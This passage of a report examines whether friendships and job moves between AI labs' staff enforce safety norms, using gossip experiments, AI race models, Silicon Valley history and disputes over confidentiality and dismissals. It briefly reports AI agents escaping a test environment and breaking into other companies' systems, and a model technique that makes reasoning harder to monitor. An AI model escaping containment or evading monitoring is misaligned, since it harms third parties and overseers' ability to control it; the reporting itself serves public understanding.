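Bernstein concluded that private norms prevail over the law only where traders find it in their interest to follow them. That may explain why the diamond dealers' system has weakened. Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reports that diamond merchants trust each other less and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

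### Gossip in the laboratory

The diamond trade had clubs, contracts of a sort and generations of shared custom, so it is hard to tell how much of its order came from gossip. *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) reports an experiment on 216 people that isolated the effect of gossip. In each round, players in groups of four received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Players got back only half a point for each point they contributed, so a purely selfish player would give nothing. Players changed groups after every round and never met the same person twice within a game, so nobody could retaliate against a cheat in person.

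Everyone played three versions of the game, each lasting six rounds. In the basic version, players contributed an average of 17.5 of their 60 points. When they could send a note about one player to that player's next group, the average rose to 29.8. When the next group could also read the notes and vote to exclude someone for a round, it rose to 42.9, even with an excluded player's contribution counted as zero.

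Contributions fell from round to round when players could only gossip, but rose when they could also exclude people. In terms of the deterrence condition, the notes made p high, and the votes to exclude gave readers an effective way to act on what they learned. Exclusion also seems to have made players more generous when they returned. After sitting out a round, they gave an average of 2.9 points more than before, while the others gave 0.3 points more over the same period. Excluding someone reduced what the rest of the group could earn, because the experimenters multiplied a three-person pot by only 1.5. Average individual earnings suffered at first, but by the fifth round they were higher in this game than in the other two.

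Gossip can also mislead, as an earlier experiment found. Sommerfeld (2008), in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, reprints the study, which he and three colleagues had published in 2007. They put 126 students into 14 groups of nine and repeatedly asked each student whether to pay €1.25 so that another player, who could never repay them, would receive €2. Sometimes the students saw the other player's past behaviour, and sometimes they saw only a short comment from someone who had seen it. The comments were broadly honest, with kinder ones going to players who had given more often. Students were more willing to give to players with kind comments than to those with harsh ones.

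In two of the later rounds, the experimenters showed students a partner's six real decisions along with a comment the experimenters had written, such as "generous player!" or "nasty miser". The students knew the comment was supposed to describe those same six decisions, but it still affected how often they gave: 75% of the time when it was positive, 62% when there was no comment, and 50% when it was negative. In a separate test with gossip alone, telling students whether the gossiper was a nice or a nasty player made no significant difference.

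If hearsay can outweigh the facts on the screen, an innocent lab can lose its good standing. That is unfair, and it weakens deterrence, because a lab has less reason to keep a norm if people may accuse it anyway. If the chance of a false accusation is q, then p is replaced by roughly p − q, which is how much a breach raises the chance of punishment. With the figures from the top row of the table, a 20% chance of a false accusation lowers the threshold from 4.32 to 2.88.

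In a follow-up experiment on 132 students, Sommerfeld found that when players had more comments to go on, they were better at directing help to those who had been helpful themselves. Dense ties between labs could have the same benefit, because someone who hears a rumour about a lab may know two or three other people who can confirm or deny it. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* treats such cross-checking and social bonding as two possible ways to keep gossip honest when people compete. AI lab staff have an obvious motive to exaggerate a competitor's faults, which matters if, as the title of another study puts it, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*.

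Gossip may have an advantage over penalties that cost money to impose. *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) reports a similar investment game played online by 265 people. Players who could gossip by sending notes contributed 7.4 points per round, compared with 6.4 for those who could not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also earned about 15% more. The option to fine other players, giving up one point for every three taken away, had no clear overall effect on contributions and reduced earnings by about 15%. When the researchers removed both options, those who had been able to gossip remained more trusting and more trustworthy.

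These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but their conditions were favourable. The players had no employer who could forbid them to talk, they could see exactly how much each person gave, and only a few dollars or euros were at stake. An engineer who reveals that a test was skipped may lose her job, and her friends may not be able to tell whether she is right.

### What is special about AI researchers

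A lab has more reason than most companies to fear its workforce's disapproval, because few people can do frontier research and rivals compete fiercely for them. A researcher who turns a lab down will probably join a competitor, so the lab loses her work and some of its lead, which makes b large. Scarcity may also raise s, because a researcher with several good offers loses little by refusing one, whereas the players in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment gave up part of their pot when they excluded someone.

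The same scarcity protects individual researchers from sanctions. McMillan and Woodruff point out that threatening to end a relationship does little if the other side can easily find a new partner. A brilliant engineer whom half the field distrusts may still have many job options in the other half. The argument that these ties help enforce safety norms is therefore more convincing for labs than for individual researchers.

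AI researchers may also care about outsiders, which whalers and diamond dealers had no need to do. Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI over safety, and some social circles around the labs, such as effective altruism, consider dangerous AI one of the world's most serious problems. People with such beliefs might punish a lab for endangering the public even if it had treated them well.

A researcher's reputation can last a whole career. Wolitzky notes that a dishonest seller on a site like eBay can close an account and return under a new name, which limits how much anyone can punish them. AI researchers can't easily start afresh, because they publish under their own names and keep meeting former colleagues at new companies. Lab founders can't either, since their record follows them to their next lab. A young researcher may work with many of the same people for decades, so δ could be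 high for her even if her employer thinks only about the next release.

### What has to be true

These ties can keep labs to safety norms only if insiders can recognise a breach and are willing to talk about it. A breach is easier to recognise when a lab has promised something definite. Fear of retaliation could keep insiders quiet. Wolitzky describes how eBay sellers answered bad ratings from buyers with bad ratings of their own until 2008, when eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings. Similarly, an employee who criticises a lab may later need a reference from it.

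Enough of the people who hear the news must believe it, agree that the lab did wrong and act on it. With δ at 0.9 and b at 1, deterring a breach worth two years of good standing requires p·s to be at least 0.22. If the news gets out half the time, about 44% of those who hear it must act. They must do something the lab would want to avoid, though not all of them have to resign or refuse a job.

The threat also works only if the gain from the breach is limited. Even if the news always got out and everyone acted on it, the threat in this example would deter only breaches worth up to nine years of good standing, and a lab might value a decisive lead more than that. A lead can also repair the lab's standing, because many researchers want to work wherever the most advanced models are. The optimistic view holds only if enough of them refuse to join the leading lab because of how it got ahead.

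## The case that these ties spread capabilities and weaken commitments

An engineer who can tell new colleagues that her old lab skipped its safety tests can also tell them how it trained its best model. On the pessimistic view, sharing the technical knowledge does more harm than exposing the misconduct does good. People who change jobs carry know-how that shrinks the leading lab's lead, and labs take more risks when they know a rival is close. Staff who expect to move on also have less reason to follow any one lab's rules.

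### Know-how that leaves with people

A lab can forbid a departing engineer to take files, but much of what she knows is tacit: hard to write down and carried mainly by the people who have it. For instance, she may have learned which promising ideas fail at large scale, and a competitor that hires her can skip testing them. Economists call this a knowledge spillover, because one firm gains from what another paid to learn.

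AnnaLee Saxenian's *Institutions and the Growth of Silicon Valley* is the classic account of how job moves speed up an industry. In the 1970s, staff turnover at the region's small technology firms averaged nearly 60% a year. Engineers who left took their skills and a growing set of contacts, and people at competing companies phoned one another for technical help. Nearly forty semiconductor companies founded there in the 1960s traced their origins to one firm, Fairchild. Saxenian argued that these moves and contacts spread techniques quickly and led to a steady flow of new companies.

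Unlike their counterparts in Silicon Valley, technology companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston, prized secrecy and loyalty. *Inside-Out* (Saxenian, 1996) reported that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which dominated the area, typically treated people who left as pariahs. The two regions had roughly the same number of technology jobs in 1975, but over the next 15 years Silicon Valley added about 150,000, three times as many as Route 128. Insiders claimed that DEC's research laboratory in Silicon Valley helped local firms such as Sun Microsystems more than it helped DEC, because its findings spread so quickly through papers and industry meetings.

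A comparison of two regions can't show that job moves caused the difference, but there is evidence that the moves were unusually common in Silicon Valley. *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2005) used American survey data and found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which may reflect the state's refusal to enforce noncompetes. In other industries, Californians changed employers no more often than anyone else.

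Fallick and colleagues also note that a firm has less reason to develop its employees' knowledge if they may take it to a competitor. In their model, if a worker has a 25% chance of leaving and would capture half the value of her work in the next job, investment in her knowledge is 12.5% lower than if she were certain to stay. Mobility can still help the industry overall, because the firm with the best design can quickly hire people from the others. They concluded that in the computer industry this benefit probably outweighs the reduced investment, but that in most other industries it probably does not. Frontier AI seems closer to the computer industry, since labs try many uncertain approaches and the best ones are worth a great deal.

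### Six months ahead, or two

Faster progress in a technology that could cause a disaster leaves less time to make it safe, whereas faster innovation in computers mostly meant better computers sooner. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes this argument about publishing AI research openly. It also applies to job moves, because they can even out what different developers know, as publishing does.

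A lab that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend four extra months on safety work and still release its model two months before the rival does. If the rival hires several of the lab's engineers and closes the gap to two months, the same four months of work would put the lab two months behind, even if nobody at either company has become more reckless.

Bostrom gives a similar example, in which a team needs six months to make a finished system controllable. He argues that in a close race, a team that stops to do this may lose the lead to a less careful one. Having more competitors near the front makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. A close race also discourages precautions that make a system slower or less capable, even if they take no time to install.

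The example assumes that the leading lab would have used its lead for safety, but the lab might have spent all six months making the model more powerful. The example also leaves out the safety know-how that engineers take with them when they change labs. If recruits from a more careful lab could cut the four months of work to one, a two-month lead would be enough. Bostrom also notes a possible advantage of close competition, which is that a single developer is less likely to end up controlling the benefits of advanced AI.

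A leading lab can also use its lead to bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology races, finds that competitors can sometimes reduce risk through a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. But if a lab's discoveries leak when its staff leave, rivals get them without promising anything in return.

### A race to cut corners

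*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

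A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which makes its expected payoff slightly less than the leader's safety level minus Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) times the leader's safety level. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1.

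When *e* is 1, a lead of 0.6 supports a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues' more surprising result is that information can make disaster more likely. They compared teams that know every team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that don't know even their own because they are too uncertain about what building AI requires. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

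| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. In the top row, where skill matters a lot and the teams are bitter rivals, a close runner-up is more common than a field of weak teams. Openness therefore makes disaster more likely there, though it makes disaster less likely in the bottom row, where skill matters less and the teams are less hostile.

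Friendships between employees of rival labs could make capabilities public in this sense even if no one shares a technique. If an engineer lets slip that her lab's next model is nearly finished, a friend at a rival learns how close the race is. If he tells his managers, they may shorten their own tests. Employees would find it hard to have the candid conversations that expose misconduct without also sharing some of this news.

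### When the racing result fails

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tiny advantage guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a team with a lower score can still win. Rivals who learn they are far apart may then compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut back on safety. In the paper's two-sided model, making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private if small leads are very likely to decide the race, and safer otherwise.

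They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The United States therefore built its own in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had only four. Better information might have slowed that race. A false rumour about a rival lab's progress could have a similar effect, and people with friends there might be able to correct it.

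Job moves also affect enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust and sharing discoveries, and people may be less desperate to beat a lab that employs their friends. In their model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), so halving both leaves safety unchanged. The model doesn't show whether the lead or the enmity falls further when staff mix. A smaller lead could even be safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

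Another assumption is that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption in a model of two states that each choose to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities in nearly every economically important field. If a state considers losing control of AI harmful enough, it is better off pausing even when its rival races. At intermediate levels of harm, both states would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will keep racing. Racing is still most tempting when the two are nearly level, which supports the worry about shrinking leads. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, but the paper's conclusion follows from assumptions that readers can check.

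Researchers inside the labs evidently feel the pressure described in these models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking the American government to support an international way to slow AI development. The signatories accept that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." That may be true only of long slowdowns, since a lab can sometimes stop for a while. Sam Altman said that OpenAI paused its own model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems.

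### The next job

High turnover could also weaken the deterrent described by the optimistic view. With δ at 0.9, good standing worth *b* in each period adds up to 9*b*, but only for someone who stays. Suppose instead that an employee has a 25% chance of leaving in each period, and that good standing with her present employer is worth nothing to her once she has left. The effective weight on the next period falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and the total value of her good standing falls to

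0.675*b*/(1 − 0.675) ≈ 2.1*b*.

If news of a breach gets out 60% of the time and 80% of those who hear it act on it, the threat deters only breaches with a gain of up to about 1, down from 4.32. An engineering manager who expects to have changed jobs before anyone discovers a skipped test has little to fear from her former colleagues.

A yearly departure rate of 25% is probably too high for some labs. SignalFire found that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for two years, which implies that about 11% left each year. The equivalent for OpenAI is about 18%. At those rates, good standing would be worth roughly 4.1*b* at Anthropic and 2.8*b* at OpenAI, still far less than 9*b*. If every employee had a 60% chance of leaving each year, as the turnover in Saxenian's small firms would suggest, good standing would be worth less than 0.6*b*.

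All these figures depend on the assumption that a reputation stays behind when its owner leaves. Let *r* be the share of its value that follows her to later jobs. With a 25% chance of leaving, her good standing is now worth

9*br* + 2.1*b*(1 − *r*).

If half the value follows her, the total is about 5.5*b*. If all of it does, the total is 9*b* again, and turnover makes no difference. Mobility might even strengthen the deterrent, because someone who often changes jobs must keep asking strangers to trust her, rather than just stay on good terms with one employer.

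The argument depends on how well a reputation carries over from one lab to another, and on what earns it. Saxenian found that Silicon Valley's engineers were loyal to their industry and region rather than to the firm that employed them. They also gave the highest status to people who took the risk of starting companies. Loyalty to a profession could support safety norms that every lab shares. But if AI researchers mainly admire technical brilliance and daring, an engineer could keep an excellent reputation as she moves between labs without anyone asking how carefully she tested her models.

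Portability doesn't help if people expect their careers to lose value soon. Axios found that some researchers believe the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running out, because AI may automate much of their work. In the calculation, a 25% yearly chance that the premium disappears has the same effect as a 25% chance of leaving, so the fall to 2.1*b* applies even to a reputation that every future employer would know about.

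### Money and mission

Rival labs compete for staff partly by offering more money, and high pay may change who applies. Suppose a lab can't tell committed applicants from those who mainly want to get rich, so it hires at random. If 100 committed people and 50 fortune-seekers apply, two-thirds of its recruits will be committed. If higher pay attracts only fortune-seekers, and 400 more of them apply, the committed share falls to 18%. Even with the same written rules, fewer of the lab's staff would then insist on following them when that was inconvenient.

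A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that all candidates go through a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Interviewers reportedly ask how candidates would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate who answered honestly said they would not be happy.

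The evidence is weak. The report of Amodei's concern relies on anonymous sources, and Outlook Business notes that two former employees disputed that the question about worthless stock is part of the process. Interviews also filter poorly because candidates can guess the right answer, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching.

The sums are large. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average employee's holding at more than $40 million. A minority with very large stakes raises that average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, at a company with about 5,300 staff. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, someone with $10 million in shares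 would lose $1 million, which might make even a sincere believer in caution slower to call for a delay.

Wealth could also make people more independent. An employee with $10 million can afford to resign on principle, and shareholders have reason to fear a scandal as well as a delay. Shares that employees can't yet sell may keep them at a lab longer, which would offset some of the effect of short horizons. Researchers told Axios that, besides pay, they care deeply about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. But someone who moves for more computing power isn't necessarily more committed to safety than someone who moves for money.

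### When the pessimistic view holds

Leaks are harmful only if recruits bring know-how that the rival would not soon have worked out itself, and only if the leading lab would have used some of its lead to be more careful. The racing argument applies only if small leads matter a great deal and friendships reduce hostility by less than job moves reduce the lead. Short time horizons weaken deterrence if a reputation for carelessness doesn't follow people to their next job, or if they expect that job not to matter. The worry about money depends on labs being unable to identify committed applicants, or on wealth changing people after they join.

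All of this is compatible with the optimistic view. In the deterrence condition, ties between labs can raise the chance that rivals' staff hear of a breach, while a closer race raises what a lab gains from it. Suppose new friendships raise that chance from 20% to 60%, and 80% of those who hear act on the news. With δ at 0.9 and *b* at 1, the largest gain that the threat deters rises from 1.44 to 4.32. If a lab's gain from skipping a test rises from 1 to 5 at the same time, it will stop running the test, but if the gain rises only from 2 to 4, it will start.

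## Whether talk between labs carries news of misconduct

People at rival labs can punish a breach only if they hear about it. They may talk often and still learn little about misconduct if they mostly discuss new techniques and which lab is ahead.

### What a well-connected outsider hears

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, doesn't work at a frontier lab but constantly talks to researchers who do. In 2026 he and Anders Woodruff tried to estimate how much he misses by being outside. They imagined giving him either one AI company's current private information or all the semi-public information about AI, including rumours, from some months in the future. They guessed that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the semi-public information came from about 2.5 months ahead. When Shlegeris asked AI company staff the same question, the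 median answer was similar.

Researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, while other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important company secrets. This counts against the optimistic view, because the people most likely to care about a safety norm are also the most discreet. The safety researchers do tell him a fair amount that is neither widely known nor commercially valuable, but an employer would be unlikely to approve of them describing a test it had skipped.

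Shlegeris and Woodruff thought that insiders' most useful advantage was knowing how labs train models to behave well, what goes wrong and what the company does about it. It would also help to know which people at a lab are trustworthy and how they would react under pressure. Shlegeris says this isn't really secret, but it is hard for an outsider to judge. Someone who has worked with a manager for two years can judge it, and takes that knowledge to their next job. Job moves may therefore spread news of conduct better than casual conversation does.

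The two also knew of little that was common knowledge across the labs but not public. Either private news seldom passes between companies, or it soon becomes public.

They warned that gossip could dwindle if AI begins to speed up AI research greatly. A lab that was well ahead would be under less pressure to release its models, so outsiders would learn less about them. Two months of progress would also matter far more than it does now, and a lab might make irreversible decisions before anyone outside could object.

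Readers objected to the estimate from both directions. One argued that insiders' real advantage is larger, because having a lab's information is worth much less than running experiments there and questioning the people who ran other experiments. Another pointed out that people inside a lab may dismiss outside research because they believe they already have the answer. A third agreed that labs have few technical secrets but disputed one piece of evidence for this, that models anyone can download are not far behind the labs' own. This reader thought the downloadable models lag further than their test scores suggest, and attributed the gap mostly to the labs' greater computing power.

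The 2.5-month figure is one well-placed observer's judgement, backed by an informal poll. It covers everything that might help make AI safe, so it doesn't show how often he hears about a breach.

### What steel engineers told their rivals

Researchers could in principle tell friends about misconduct without revealing technical secrets. Engineers in the steel industry routinely made similar choices about what to share. In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), Eric von Hippel studied American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. He interviewed managers at the four largest firms, six others chosen at random, and one, Quanex, that people in the industry had described as unusual. All except Quanex regularly traded private know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff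 to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

A typical trade began when an engineer with a problem phoned someone he had met at a conference. The person he called refused if the answer was vital to his own firm's competitive position, but answered as well as he could if it was useful but not crucial and the caller seemed likely to be able to help him one day. Nobody kept count of favors, but people who received help felt strongly that they owed some in return. A manager at Bayou Steel told von Hippel that how much his firm shared "depends on what the other guy knows". Quanex did not take part because it thought it had nothing to learn from the others, though some of them disagreed.

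The engineers sometimes misjudged what to share. One firm was the only minimill able to roll a particular shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton when a typical minimill product cost about $284 a ton to make. It kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department. Firms that avoided sharing with direct rivals also knew that anyone they did tell might pass the information on.

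Von Hippel's evidence on trading comes from managers' own accounts, which were detailed and very similar, but he could not check them. His early interviews in other industries suggested that trading was widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered metals.

AI researchers could apply the same test to news of misconduct, telling a friend that their lab had cut short its safety testing but not how it trained the model. They have less reason to share, however. A steel engineer who shared a technique could expect a useful one in return, and his managers usually knew about the trading and approved. A researcher who reveals her own lab's misconduct gives competitors something to use against it, and her managers would not approve. Von Hippel asked only about know-how, so his study doesn't show whether the engineers also warned each other about misconduct, such as a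 firm running dangerous furnaces.

### Contracts that kept former staff quiet

Until May 2024, many people who left OpenAI risked losing shares probably worth millions of dollars if they criticised it. Their exit agreement included a non-disparagement term, which bars a current or former employee from criticising the company. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement, reported that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Former employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the shares they had already earned.

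The ban on mentioning the agreement further weakened informal enforcement. Normally, if ten people leave a lab and none of them complains, a friend at another company can be somewhat reassured. Under OpenAI's terms, the friend could not tell whether a former employee was content or was barred from voicing a serious complaint.

Sam Altman apologised in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the provision threatening to do so. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. On May 23 the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From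 Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also said it would drop the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and release former staff from it, except those whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them.

Every former employee who had received these papers knew about the terms, yet the public learned of them from a journalist. Staff at other labs may have heard earlier from friends, but if so, that did not end the practice. OpenAI changed course within days of the press coverage.

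Two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except their employers. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help much because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

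The signatories asked companies to stop banning risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of any lab to give his name.

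William Saunders, one of the signatories, drew a distinction much like the steel engineers' in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined trade secrets as information that another organisation could use to copy a system. Confidential information is broader and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. An employee could therefore describe a meeting at which managers overruled a safety team without helping a competitor build anything. But an agreement that covers all confidential information forbids employees from describing that meeting, just as it forbids them from sharing a training method.

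Former staff have since made serious accusations publicly. In a court filing in April 2025, Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity". According to Fortune (2025), Markov said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew about certain company practices and how involved he was in them. Two months later, two watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection drawn from insiders' accounts, legal documents and press coverage (Nolan, 2025). Markov's filing contains the kind of news that, on the optimistic view, people carry from one lab to another, but it is also an accusation by a competitor's employee in support of one side in a lawsuit.

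### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Press reports identified them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

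OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had shown a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies, but it gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a later statement, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

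All three disputed this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property and called the stated grounds a pretext.

Wang's case concerned an executive's inbox, which OpenAI had allowed her to use for recruiting. In their October 8 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that she had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she later opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

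The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. METR declined to comment to NPR, OpenAI has not published its findings, and the former employees have an interest in defending their own account. Whoever is right, staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so they may avoid any that seem risky. Korbak and colleagues reported that their former coworkers had already become afraid to speak. OpenAI denied punishing people for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including one to support open discussion with outside safety researchers.

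Such caution could hinder work like Balesni's. He was helping several companies agree on commitments to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning and spot signs of bad behaviour. Building such a norm takes long conversations between staff at rival companies.

It also shows why the steel engineers' method can fail in AI. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a secret technique, which raised concerns that the company would find the model harder to monitor. The three researchers denied leaking the story, and wrote that it had undermined their work on limits that would apply to every company. The technique is a warning sign to anyone who wants labs to keep their models monitorable, but it may also be a useful idea for a competitor, and an insider could hardly explain the danger without revealing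 part of how it works.

### What staff can say now

OpenAI staff could criticise the company much more freely in 2026 than in 2024. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes posts that the three researchers wrote under their own names while still working there. Balesni put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 10%. About three weeks before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

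People at other labs were outspoken too. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed his concerns. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes loose company policies that let researchers "trash rivals" on social media, and attributes this freedom largely to the scarcity of top researchers.

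Most of these public statements are opinions about how dangerous AI is or where a company is heading. They might persuade someone to avoid a lab, but an engineer elsewhere can't learn from them which promise the lab broke, or when. A specific account of a breach usually depends on confidential information, and staff have gained much less freedom to reveal that than to call their employer reckless. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling confidential information.

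Outside evaluators now provide some of that evidence. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and in late August they published a report on the attack's scale and the agents' behavior. They described their investigation as brief. On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access. Their reports can reach every lab at once and don't depend on an employee confiding in a friend, but OpenAI decides what the evaluators see.

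### How far to trust a rumour

When insiders can't publish evidence, people at other labs rely on hearsay. The stories they hear are selective, because people repeat what is surprising and seldom mention that a lab ran all its tests as promised. Tellers may also want to run down a competitor or justify their own career choices. An engineer who turned down OpenAI for Anthropic, or the reverse, may enjoy a story that makes the choice look wise.

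Hearsay can also be too vague to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers of the *Right to Warn* letter, gave press interviews when it appeared. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his only specific complaint concerned Microsoft, which some employees thought had put a newer GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before anyone had tested it properly. The company denied this at the time. An engineer at another lab would have had little basis for judging the claim except whether she trusted Kokotajlo or Microsoft more.

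The people or companies accused may have no chance to reply. Korbak and colleagues complained of rumours that they had shared a memo meant for OpenAI's board, which OpenAI had never put to them. New York's diamond dealers, by contrast, could post a rebuttal on their club's bulletin board.

Rumours can easily mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs skip an important test before 10% of releases, and that rumours of a skipped test follow 60% of those releases and 15% of the others. In 1,000 releases there would be 60 true rumours and 135 false ones. Only 31% of the rumours would be true, even though a rumour is four times as likely when a lab has skipped a test.

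A second, equally reliable account from an independent source raises the chance that the story is true from 31% to 64%, and a third raises it to 88%. But if all three people heard the story from the same engineer, the chance is still 31%. The dense network of friendships that helps people compare accounts also makes it more likely that several versions come from one person. A careful listener would ask how each person knows, but that person may not be free to answer.

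### Which breaches people would hear about

How likely news is to get out also depends on the type of breach. The assessments below are rough judgements, based on how many people would know about the breach and what they would risk by talking.

| Breach | Who would know | Would rivals' staff hear? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab releases a model without a system card | Anyone who looks | Almost certainly, without any gossip |
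| Managers break a promise to give a safety team time or computing power | The whole team | Probably, since its members have a grievance and can describe it without revealing a technique |
| Managers cut a safety test short | The testers and those who approve releases | Perhaps, if the testers realise that it broke a commitment |
| Engineers adopt a design that makes a model harder to monitor | The engineers working on it | Perhaps, but the story may carry a trade secret with it |
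| Executives decide to release a model whatever the tests show | A handful of people | Probably not |

News of a breach is much more likely to reach another lab when many people know about it. If each person who knows has a 5% chance of telling someone at another lab, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them talks is 79% when 30 people know and 14% when only three do.

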